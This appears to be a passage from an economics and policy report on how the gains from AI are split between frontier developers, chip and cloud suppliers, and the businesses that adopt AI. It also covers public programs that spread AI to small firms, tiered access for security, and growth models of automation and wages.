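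Other studies link AI to growth but don't establish which causes the other. In *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian 2026), economists at Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs matched spending to workforce records at more than 21,000 American firms and found that employment grew 10 percent at firms that adopted AI. But AI may not have caused that growth, because firms that expect to grow also buy more software. In the Census study, firms that used AI in more functions performed better commercially but were also more likely to report cutting jobs because of it, although only 2 percent of firms using AI had done so. The OECD working paper attributes part of AI users' productivity lead to skills and technology they already had, the same selection bias that affected the studies of factory advice.

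### More code, but little more software

Businesses have adopted AI most heavily in programming. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits (saved sets of changes to a program) credited to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier.

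In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of this reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who now appear not to use AI use it privately.

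| Stage of the work | Increase after adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code, decide whether it is worth releasing and release it, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps. They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not, and a growing share of the apps had almost no users.

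The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, which could be where large firms gain most. It also covers tools only up to early 2026, and better models may take over more of the reviewing. Still, its findings suggest that suppliers and users could fare differently, because an AI developer that charges by the token earns money when a customer's programmers generate code, whether or not anyone uses the program. Demirer and colleagues estimate that adopters now make about twice as many commits for each release as they did before.

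### What would count as suppliers capturing the gains

Suppose AI saves a law firm $1,000 of work a month, and the firm pays a frontier developer $200 for it. The developer pays a cloud company $120 for computing. The cloud company spends $70 of that on chips, which cost the chip maker $20 to produce.

| Company | Takes in or saves | Pays out | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | $1,000 | $200 | $800 |
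| Frontier developer | $200 | $120 | $80 |
| Cloud company | $120 | $70 | $50 |
| Chip maker | $70 | $20 | $50 |

The three suppliers report $390 in total revenue from the customer's $200 because the same dollars pass through several companies. Together they keep $180, or 18 percent of the gain. If the developer also spends $90 a month training its next model, it loses $10 a month, even if its revenue is growing fast. As with the tool that saved farms $100 an acre, competition could push law firms to pass most of the $800 on to their clients without changing what the suppliers earn.

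The best evidence that suppliers are capturing the gains would be lasting profits after they have paid for computing, equipment and research. Revenue is weaker evidence because a company can grow quickly by selling below cost, in which case its investors are paying for part of what users gain. Evidence that customers gain would be a falling price for the same piece of work, first for the firms that buy AI and then for the people who buy from those firms.

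### Developers' shares and prices

Market shares among frontier developers change within months. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time among businesses that use Ramp, with 34.4 percent paying Anthropic and 32.3 percent paying OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By October the shares were 44.8 percent for Anthropic and 40.6 percent for OpenAI, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, had gained 2.2 points in a month to reach 6.3 percent. These figures count paying businesses and don't measure how much they spend.

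Only 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent, or about half of those that paid for AI, paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. A customer with accounts at both can move work from one to the other in an afternoon, which limits how much either can charge. Cotton growers could not limit Monsanto's prices as much because they chose seed only once a season.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price its customers paid for a million tokens fell 41 percent between March and late summer 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68. Kharazian reports a further 21 percent drop in a single month in the autumn. Businesses' spending on tokens grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic in October, so customers got roughly a quarter more tokens for almost the same money.

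Some of that fall comes from customers choosing cheaper models. Suppose a leading model costs $2 per million tokens and a standard one costs 40 cents. If the leading model's share of tokens drops from 53 to 45 percent, the average price falls by 10 percent even though neither model's price has changed. Measuring how much more customers get for their money requires holding quality fixed. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* did this for models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a general knowledge test. Their price per million tokens fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a 280-fold drop.

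No supplier kept that gain for long. But customers move to better models as they appear. In October 2026 leading models still accounted for 69.5 percent of spending by Ramp's customers, and newer systems often use many more tokens to finish a task. A firm's bill can therefore rise even as every list price falls.

### Chips, data centers and Anthropic's shares

Chip makers are the clearest case of suppliers keeping a large share of the gains from AI. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI, reported a profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2025. After research costs, that is about 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales.

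The cloud companies' position is less certain, because they are among Nvidia's main customers. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend about $760 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, and that their combined stock of these assets will approach $2 trillion by 2030. If the assets last five years, they will lose about $400 billion of value each year, roughly what the five companies earned in total in 2025. Unless the companies bring in a great deal of new income, their profits will fall and their shareholders will have paid for cheap computing that other people used.

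A stock price is weak evidence of who uses AI or who is paid for it, as Anthropic's shares show. The company went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion, the largest offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Within a week they had fallen below the offering price, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* By December 4 they were about 45 percent above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*.

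In about two weeks, Anthropic's implied value went from $1.75 trillion to less than $1.5 trillion and then to almost $2.2 trillion. Customers' spending on Claude, Anthropic's model, cannot have changed nearly that much. A share price reflects investors' guesses about profits over many years. An investor who wants a year's profit to equal 4 percent of the price would accept a $1.75 trillion valuation only if they expected Anthropic to eventually earn about $70 billion a year. It might, if it stays ahead, or if AI transforms the economy and the owners of AI collect much of the gains. The price swings mainly show that investors disagree about this. Anthropic must now publish regular accounts, and its profit margins will be much better evidence than its share price of how much of the gains from AI it keeps.

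### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. The owner of a leading model can charge a premium only for what open-weight models cannot yet do, which may be very little in answering routine customer questions but a lot in the hardest programming.

Few American businesses seem to use open-weight models so far. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) tracks payments to model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including open-weight ones. In June, 5.8 percent of the businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform, and 96.4 percent of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp saw this as part of the reason the two developers had not made broad price cuts, but within about two months both had announced a series of them. Open-weight models may have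 contributed even though few firms had switched, because a developer can cut prices to keep customers from leaving. But competition from SpaceXAI and between OpenAI and Anthropic could explain the cuts equally well.

The Republican chairs of two House committees describe a much broader trend. In a report of November 20, 2026, they found that startups and large companies alike were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. Ramp's figures may miss much of this use, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers pays no model-serving platform, and neither does a small firm whose software supplier has built a Chinese model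 into its product. But a few well-known examples do not show how common the practice is.

The chairs call the trend a security risk and want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Whether or not the security concern is justified, a ban would remove some of the competition that holds down the price of American models, much as the farms in the worked example would pay more if they lost the free alternative. The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models, which would restore that competition.

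Advising small businesses about cheaper models would hardly affect the developers' income. Ramp customers that use model-serving platforms spent a median of $248 per employee in June, about 23 times as much as the typical business that paid for AI, so the firms with the most to save already know where to find cheaper models. If Kharazian's estimate is right, the other 99 percent of businesses provide only a fifth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. That revenue would fall by 10 percent if a program persuaded all of them to halve their spending with the two companies. If the program instead taught them all to use AI twice as much at the same prices, it would rise by 20 percent.

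## Public programs to spread AI

Most of the programs governments are building to spread AI aim to help small businesses use it. Their supporters write much less about what frontier developers will earn as a result. Those earnings depend on what each program provides, because advice, a paid subscription, time on a public computer and a free model each send money to different companies.

### The case for an AI extension service

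Frazier argues that a large company can pay employees to study AI, while the owner of a hardware store has to learn about it after closing. Small firms may also be unable to afford the "pro" accounts that come with the best models, so even owners who make the effort may be using weaker ones. Public universities employ many AI experts, but they write mostly for each other. Frazier wants Congress to direct the universities to send people to small businesses, as the Smith-Lever Act did for farms. These agents would also warn owners about bad products, such as hiring software that favors applicants for reasons unrelated to their qualifications.

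Small American firms seem to have a lot of room to improve. ITIF's *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* reports that they are 47 percent as productive as large firms, compared with an average of 60 percent in other advanced economies. Some of the gap between small and large firms probably exists because they run different kinds of business, and advice can't make a barbershop as productive per worker as an oil refinery.

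In *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, the OECD gives two reasons why markets may spread AI to small firms too slowly without government help, even if it is useful to them. A firm that tries AI and fails gives other firms useful information but earns nothing for it, so too few firms experiment. Consultants and software companies also tend to serve large customers first, because dealing with many small ones costs more.

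Supporters also argue that the network for spreading AI already exists. SeedAI counts extension offices in nearly every county and more than 1,000 small business development centers, publicly funded offices that advise local firms. Participants in its workshop reported that projects last longer when they start from a local problem. For example, researchers at New Mexico State University learned that cattle farmers needed a way to track their animals before the researchers brought up AI. These reports come from people who run such programs, but they fit the startup trial, where examples of AI use helped firms that already had the tools.

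In *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, the think tank CSIS instead worries that the United States has built data centers faster than businesses have found uses for them, and that the investment will not pay off unless demand catches up. It wants colleges to train young people as "adoption facilitators" and place them in local firms. The government would fund this by reimbursing more of the overhead on participating colleges' research grants. The facilitators might help small firms a lot, but an important purpose of the plan is to find customers for AI suppliers.

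### Seven kinds of help

The OECD studied 19 institutions that help firms adopt AI, in the G7 countries and Singapore, and sorted what they do into seven mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What the firm gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology extension | Experts who adapt existing AI to its problem | The MEP's advice to small factories |
| Grants for business research | Money to develop an AI application, which the firm often has to match | A British program in which startups solve problems that manufacturers set |
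| Business advice | Help judging whether it is ready for AI, or applying for grants | Small business development centers |
| Grants for applied public research | A part in a university project, which may take from months to over ten years | Joint projects between universities and industry |
| Networks | Contacts with sellers, investors and other users | AI-Ready America's state hubs |
| On-the-job training | Courses for its staff and managers | Short courses in data engineering or AI strategy |
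| Information and open-source code | Data and software to build on | Public guidance and free models |

The institutions told the OECD that firms hesitate to adopt AI mainly because they cannot predict whether it will be profitable, and that managers struggle to connect it with the problems they face at work. That supports spending on the first and third mechanisms. But the interviews took place in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when using AI usually meant building a system for one company. None of the seven mechanisms provides subscriptions to commercial models, which are now the easiest form of AI support for a government to buy.

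Programs that use the same mechanism can serve very different firms. Canada's Vector Institute runs a program that small firms can join for free. An AI center at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, in Italy, works only with technologically advanced companies whose projects are close to market, and the companies pay about 70 percent of the cost. The Italian center may well get more from each project, but it does little for firms that lack absorptive capacity.

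### Bills in Congress

Four bills would give American small businesses some kind of help with AI, and none of them sets aside money for it.

The House passed the *AI for Main Street Act* on January 20, 2026. It would require small business development centers to offer guidance and training on AI but authorizes no additional funds. The Senate referred it to its small business committee six days later, and BillTrack50 listed no further action as of June. A week after the House vote, SeedAI's participants concluded that these centers lack the staff and training to add AI to their work. Without new money, counselors who took on AI would have less time for loans and business plans. Salesforce, which sells AI tools to businesses, endorsed the Senate version, according to Senator Young (2026).

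The *AI-WISE Act* (2025), which a House committee approved in December 2025, would have the Small Business Administration post free lessons on AI, including how to judge whether a tool is worth adopting. The lessons could not favor one company's model over similar ones, which would stop officials from steering customers to that company. But a strict reading might also stop them from telling a florist that a free model would do the job as well as the one she pays for. Such advice is the main way a diffusion program can reduce a supplier's income.

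The House passed the *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* on February 23, 2026. The bill would have NIST, which oversees the MEP, publish guidance and case studies for firms of different sizes, if Congress provides the money. A document on a government website is much less likely to be read than the case studies in the startup trial. After four years, NIST would report to Congress on what it published and what people thought of it, but it would not have to find out whether any business did better.

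The fourth bill has the most demanding reporting rules. Senators Jerry Moran and Maria Cantwell's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2026* would have the Commerce Department develop training with the MEP and would let the department award grants to organizations that teach it. The department would have to report each year on how the training affected firms' revenue, sales and workforce. The reports would start two years after the bill became law and the program would end after three years, so Congress would see one or two reports at most. The reports would also have the usual selection problem unless the department assigned some of the training by lottery, which the draft doesn't require. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, at least a quarter of the grant money would go to rural or underserved areas, but the draft text the committee posted doesn't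 include that rule.

The training bill relies on the MEP, which the president's budget for 2027 proposed to abolish.

### AI-Ready America

The largest American program so far is the National Science Foundation's (NSF) *TechAccess: AI-Ready America*. In March 2026 the NSF invited proposals for up to 56 hubs, one for each state and territory and the District of Columbia. Each hub will get $1 million a year for three years, and possibly a fourth. The program's total is $168 million to $224 million. The Labor Department, the Small Business Administration and the part of the USDA that oversees extension are partners.

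A hub keeps a public list of AI courses and services in its state, writes a strategic plan, and brings together colleges, employers and agencies, but does little teaching itself. It is also supposed to arrange hands-on help for small businesses and local governments, where possible through extension offices and small business development centers. NSF planned to start with 10 states, whose proposals were due on July 16, 2026. The last group's proposals are due in July 2027, so results are a long way off.

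The hubs have little funding. If all 56 were running, they would spend $56 million a year, or about $9 for each American firm with employees, while the federal government alone spends about $300 per farm on extension. Every hub gets the same amount, which comes to $3.66 a year for each small business in Kansas and $1.44 in Washington State, counting the self-employed. Smith-Lever extension funding, however, depends mostly on population.

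Each state's plan must include data collection and evaluation. Measuring the hubs' effect by comparing states would be difficult because states compete for the early places, and those that win are probably better organized. The hubs may also be too small to visibly affect statewide figures. A hub that helped 1,000 businesses a year in Washington State would reach about one in 700. NSF would learn more by having each hub choose some of the businesses it helps by lottery and following their revenue.

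### Europe, the G7 and Singapore

The European Union's digital innovation hubs are closer to a working extension service. The more than 200 hubs are mostly partnerships between universities, research institutes and business associations. A small manufacturer can go to one to try out a technology before buying it, train staff, or get help finding investors. The EU set aside €329 million for the hubs through 2023. It usually covers half of a hub's cost, and national and regional governments pay most of the rest. Together, the EU and matching funds come to about €25 for each of the EU's roughly 25 million small and medium-sized firms, spread over several years.

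The hubs survey clients on their use of digital technology before and after helping them. This is better than only asking whether they were satisfied. But firms across Europe have been adopting AI quickly, so a client's score would probably have risen even without the hub. The survey also doesn't measure how much money a firm makes.

The G7 countries agreed in 2025 to help small firms adopt AI and later published *The SME AI adoption blueprint*. The blueprint is a set of recommendations, so it has no budget or clients to evaluate. It reports that larger firms in Italy are 4.7 times as likely as smaller ones to use AI, compared with 1.7 times in the United States.

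The blueprint sorts small firms into four types by how complex their AI tools are and how widely they use them. "Novices" use ready-made tools for a few tasks, "optimisers" use them across the business, "explorers" try custom systems, and "transformers" have built most of their operations around AI. The G7 recommends basic training and cheap internet and cloud services for novices, and shared computing and research partnerships for explorers. Matching help to the type of firm makes sense, but cheap access alone could hurt some novices, as it did the weaker owners in the Kenyan trial.

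AI Singapore, a national program that began in 2017 with up to S$150 million over five years, used six of the OECD's seven mechanisms, more than any other institution in the study. In its 100 Experiments scheme, a company brings a problem that no existing product solves, and AI Singapore's researchers and engineers spend months building a solution. At first the program paid up to S$250,000 per project if the company matched the amount. It also trains apprentices, and many of them work on these projects. Each company gets substantial help, but even several hundred projects would reach a tiny share of the country's businesses. Counts of finished projects also can't show whether the companies would otherwise have hired someone to do the same work.

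### The cost of reaching every employer

About six million American firms have employees. The MEP's older figures imply a cost of roughly $40,000 per client, so helping every firm once at that rate would cost $240 billion. Farm extension, including research, costs about $1,000 per farm each year, and the same spending per firm would total $6 billion a year.

Newer figures raise both estimates. Congress gave the MEP $175 million for 2026. Federal money covers between a third and a half of the centers' budgets, so their combined budget is probably $350 million to $525 million. If the MEP still serves about 8,000 clients a year, the cost per client is $44,000 to $66,000. The federal government provided $561.7 million for extension in 2024. If that is still about a fifth of the total, extension spends $2.8 billion, or $1,500 per farm. Much of this pays for youth clubs and family education. If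 only a quarter goes to farming advice, the cost is closer to $370 per farm.

| Kind of help | Cost per firm | Cost for six million firms |
|---|---|---|
| MEP, older figures | $40,000 | $240 billion, once |
| MEP, updated | $44,000–$66,000 | $260–390 billion, once |
| Extension, older figures | $1,000 | $6 billion a year |
| Extension, updated | $1,500 | $9 billion a year |
| Extension, farming advice only | $370 | $2 billion a year |

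The two models are closer in cost than they look, because the MEP helps only about 2 percent of small manufacturers a year. Reaching the same share of all employers would mean helping 120,000 firms a year, at a cost of $5 billion to $8 billion. A government could spend about the same amount on either a lot of help for a few firms or a little advice for every firm. If an adviser costs $120,000 a year, including travel and an office, $6 billion would pay for 50,000 advisers. Each would cover 120 firms and have less than two working days a year for each one.

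Most employers are too small to justify expensive advice. The best evidence on the MEP suggests that its advice raised productivity at the smallest plants by perhaps 3 to 5 percent. Suppose AI advice raises output by 3 percent and each worker produces $100,000 a year. A firm with ten workers gains $30,000 a year, so $40,000 of advice pays for itself in 16 months. A firm with two workers gains $6,000 a year, so the same advice takes almost seven years to pay off, by which time the AI tools will be very different. More than half of American employers have fewer than five workers, so a national service would have to rely mostly on short visits, group classes and online material. In Colombia, advising car parts makers in groups cost about $10,000 a firm and worked at least as well as individual consulting. Even at that price, advising six million firms would cost $60 billion.

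### What each kind of program does to the developer's share

Suppose a car repair shop could save $300 a month by using an AI assistant. A frontier developer sells the assistant for $30 a month, and running it costs the developer $10. An open-weight model does this job equally well. The table shows the monthly results if the shop uses the help well.

| What the program provides | Shop gains | Developer keeps | Taxpayers pay |
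|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on using the $30 assistant | $270 | $20 | $20 for the adviser |
| A free subscription to the assistant | $300 | $20 | $30 |
| The open-weight model on a public computer | $300 | $0 | $15 |
| A publicly funded open-weight model, which a private host runs for $12 | $288 | $0 | The cost of training it |

Like the tool for farms, advice brings the developer a new customer but does not change the developer's share of the gain, unless the adviser recommends a cheaper model or tells the owner the shop does not need AI.

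When the government provides free AI subscriptions, it is buying more of the developer's product. ITIF proposes grants and tax credits to help small firms buy AI tools. Singapore already has a similar scheme, which covers up to half the cost of approved software, with a limit of S$30,000 a year per firm. Buying subscriptions for six million US firms would cost $2 billion a year at $28 a month, which is what the median paying small business spent in 2025. About a quarter of small businesses with employees have already paid for AI, so up to $500 million of the $2 billion might replace money they were spending anyway. The other $1.5 billion would be new income for AI companies and the software firms that resell their models.

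Subsidies can also raise prices. A shop owner who pays $30 herself will compare products, but if the government pays the whole bill, she has no reason to object if the price rises to $60. A fixed grant would avoid most of this problem if she could spend it on any product and keep some of it when she chose a cheap one. The government could also ask companies, including those that host open-weight models, to bid for the contract. With six million possible customers, it should be able to get a much better price than a single shop can.

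CSIS suggests the companies could offer discounts to businesses that hire its facilitators. That would cost taxpayers less, but discounts are also a normal way to win customers. Pioneer's salesmen did much the same with hybrid corn seed.

Public computing power can bypass the developer, but only if it runs a model that the developer does not own. Most current programs are meant for science. In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program for regional AI computing hubs, starting with 10 (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). NSF designed the hubs for researchers, students and educators, so the repair shop would get nothing directly. The sum is also tiny compared with what the cloud companies spend. A public computer still needs chips, so much of the money may go to Nvidia.

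*Expanding AI Adoption Can Help Create Jobs* (Baksy and Gupta, 2023) proposes a public "clearinghouse" where small firms could combine government data, ready-made models and rented computing power. For example, an ice cream shop could train a model on its own sales and past weather to predict demand. The plan is dated, because the shop can now give its sales records to a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a forecast. A free public place to run models would still be useful, mainly because it would give small firms an alternative if commercial AI prices rose. But Baksy and Gupta would let private cloud companies supply the computing, so some public money would go to them.

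Publishing a model's weights probably does the most to limit what developers can charge, because any company can then run the model and compete on price. To keep the repair shop as a customer, the developer of the $30 assistant can charge at most $12 plus whatever its own model's extra quality is worth to the shop. Shops that never switch also pay less.

Governments can train such models themselves or pay others to do it. Singapore committed S$70 million in 2023 to language models for Southeast Asia, and AI Singapore publishes the weights of its SEA-LION models, which handle languages such as Thai and Indonesian better than many commercial models did. This is the closest parallel in AI to Embrapa's work on crops for Brazilian conditions. But later versions of SEA-LION are built on models that Google, Meta and Alibaba published. If those companies stopped releasing their weights, a small public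 laboratory would have to pay for much more of the work or fall behind.

None of these programs takes money from the developers. A bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in September 2026 would do so by requiring the companies that benefit most from AI to pay into a trust fund for workers. This kind of redistribution could run alongside any of these programs.

### Security and tiered access

The strongest models can find flaws in software and break into computer networks, and they may help people make biological weapons. Critics argue that a program that puts such models in every small business also makes them easier for criminals to get.

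The risk of misuse depends on what the program provides. Teaching a plumber to write invoices with a chatbot helps criminals very little. Developers that sell subscriptions and operators of public computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. But nobody can take back a model's weights after people have downloaded them, and users can usually remove the safeguards by training the model a little more. The security objection is therefore strongest against open weights, which are also the best way to limit the developers' share of the gains. The goals of preventing misuse and limiting that share conflict most for the newest and most capable models.

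Tiered access is a compromise. Frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI already offer a general version of their models that refuses the most dangerous requests, and let some organizations, such as cybersecurity firms, apply for a version with fewer limits. Most small businesses lose almost nothing by using the general version, since they don't need to break into computer networks. Even a generous diffusion program that gave every small firm the general version could avoid most of the danger.

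The small firms that lose are those whose work falls in a restricted area, such as a five-person security consultancy or a company that maintains computers for rural hospitals. The time and paperwork needed to apply for access add another fixed cost of adoption. If an application costs $5,000 in staff time, that is $1,000 per worker at the consultancy and $5 per worker at a competitor with a thousand. A large company may also find it easier to show that it can be trusted. Public advisers could prepare applications for small firms, or a public agency could check a firm once and have every developer accept the result. This might be one of the cheaper things an AI extension service could do, because few firms would need it.

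Tiers can also raise prices. If only two or three developers may sell a capability and nobody may publish weights that include it, buyers have no free alternative and sellers can charge more. A developer that decides which firms qualify could also turn away a customer that competes with it, whereas a public agency would have less reason to.

The restrictions may not last, since the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading ones. Restricting today's strongest model gives defenders time to fix the flaws it can find, but the capability then becomes widely available unless governments also stop developers, including those in China, from releasing later models. A diffusion program could use the same delay by giving small firms last year's capabilities as open weights, after security testers have had time to learn what they can do, and providing the newest ones only through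 accounts that can be monitored. Small firms would always be somewhat behind, which could cost them the profits that go to early adopters. But most of them do not yet make full use of the models they already have.

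## Models of an economy transformed by AI

The farmers and factory owners in the earlier studies kept working after they adopted new technologies. Hybrid corn still needed someone to plant it, so it made a farmer's time and land worth more, at least until the price of corn fell. AI that did most work would not need the farmer. In most growth models of such an economy, the gains eventually go to whoever owns the machines. Other researchers expect AI to spread much more slowly, which would give people decades to benefit from learning to use it.

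### When income moves from wages to owners

Much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If firms use 2 percent more machines per worker when machines get 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity is 2.

Suppose workers earn 60 percent of all income, machine owners earn 40 percent, and the number of machines per worker then doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 2, firms easily find uses for the new machines, so rents fall by only 29 percent relative to wages and the owners' share rises to 49 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, rents fall by 75 percent relative to wages and the owners' share drops to 25 percent. If it is 1, the shares do not change.

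*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same condition for AI. More AI lowers labor's share of income only if the elasticity is above 1. Wages in dollars rise as long as the elasticity is below 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. If α is one third, the threshold is 3, so at an elasticity between 1 and 3, more AI raises wages but lowers labor's share of income.

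*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, argues that AI will make machines a much closer substitute for people. Albrecht's reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor well below 1, which implies that more machines should raise labor's share of income. Those estimates are weak evidence against Trammell and Patel because they come from economies in which machines could do only some tasks. According to *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, labor's share falls when machines become able to do new tasks, whatever the elasticity.

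In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model automation task by task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing each one takes, and assume that machines can do every task below a line that rises over time. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by pushing workers into the remaining tasks. Investment in new machines makes those tasks more valuable. If automation outruns investment, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, so some workers do work that machines could also do. Everyone's wage then falls to what a machine would cost for the same work.

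| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of tasks each year, never all | Rise at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then recover and grow with output |

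The 5- and 20-year figures come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts. They show that wages can collapse while there are still some tasks that only people can do. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the theory, states a stricter condition, that labor's share of income collapses only if machines can eventually do every job.

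Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, is more hopeful about wages but not about labor's share in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI can eventually do any job with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. People then earn at most what it would cost to replace them with computers. If the computing for an hour of plumbing costs $50, a plumber earns about $50 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing power. Workers receive half of all income when computers supply another 100 units, but only 1 percent when computers supply 9,900, although wages have not changed.

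That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the economy's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which would make all the computers together equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But the estimate of computing capacity dates from 2023, and an AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo also argues that total wages could not fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This assumes that workers need only their own skill, but they also need land, energy and machines, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers use machines before full automation, which helps explain why wages can collapse in that model but not in Restrepo's. Even in Restrepo's model, the lower limit applies only to total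 wages, and an individual's wage can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that person was needed for.

Automation can also make existing fortunes grow faster. In the model in *Uneven Growth* (2022), the return on wealth exceeds the rate at which people discount the future by the product of three numbers: the yearly chance that a fortune dissipates, a measure of how reluctant people are to postpone spending, and capital's share of income. With invented values of 4 percent, 2 and 25 percent, the gap is 2 percentage points a year. If automation doubles capital's share, the gap grows to 4 points.

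### What access is worth when AI needs no partner

Suppose a bookkeeper charges $40 an hour, and an AI system learns to do the same work for $4 an hour in computing costs. If she is the only bookkeeper who has the system, she can keep charging $40 and make $36 on each hour of work. Once every bookkeeper has it, competition pushes the price down to $4, so clients save the $36 and bookkeepers earn nothing by running the system. Her own labor is then worth $4 an hour too.

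The result is different if the AI does four fifths of the work and she must do the rest. Work that took her an hour now takes 12 minutes and $3.20 of computing, so she can do five times as much. If the price of that work falls to $15, she makes $59 an hour after paying for computing, up from $40. A diffusion program can help her by teaching her to use the AI well, because her time is still scarce. When the AI can do all the work, there is little to teach, and an AI that can keep the books can presumably also explain to a beginner how to use it.

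Access would still save her money as a customer, since she could get legal advice or a business plan for the cost of the computing. It would also protect firms that own something scarce. A café on a busy corner can use AI to cut its costs and still profit from the location, but without AI it might lose its customers to the café across the street. Access of this kind mostly prevents losses, like the free lessons in the worked farm example.

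In these models, the owners who gain are those who own computing power, and they need not be frontier developers. Restrepo treats AGI as a recipe that anyone with enough computers can use, which resembles a world in which the best models are open-weight. In such a world, data center owners would still collect rent even if developers charged nothing for their models. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first, then the same returns as any other capital once companies have built enough of it, which may take a long time. Wide access to models could therefore wipe out the developers' share without much raising the incomes of people who own no capital.

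### The case that adoption will take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of a sudden transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, deciding to use those products, and slowly reorganizing whole industries around them. Each step has its own limits on speed, and better models remove few of those limits.

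Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity, which hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the value of a task to fall once machines can do it, so that people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do.

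If they are right, AI will depend on other inputs for a long time, and firms with good managers, trained staff and usable data will profit most from it. Diffusion policy would then matter more than in models of full automation. They want governments to invest in what they call the complements of automation, such as training, open government data and a more reliable power grid, because private firms will spend too little on things that benefit everyone. They also support redistribution, with governments compensating people who lose from automation, and suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

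In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They say they would be more likely to be wrong if AI began improving itself by automating AI research. Narayanan (2026) made this exception again in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, though he did not expect any laboratory breakthrough to put everyone out of work at once.

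### What the evidence from 2026 supports

The share of American firms using AI has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. At that pace, 90 percent of firms would be using it by late 2034. That would be faster than the spread of hybrid corn, which took 27 years to reach nearly all corn acreage, but still gradual. AI use has grown faster in some places. Brookings reports that the share of Singapore's small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2 percent in 2023 to 14.5 percent in 2024.

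These figures count any use at all, but Narayanan and Kapoor care about how much people do with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of work hours. The executives surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 were still using it for only an hour and a half a week. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the full change could take a century (*When will average people feel AI's impact?*, 2026). Vinsel told historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). Lambert and Vinsel offer impressions rather than measurements, but their views fit the surveys.

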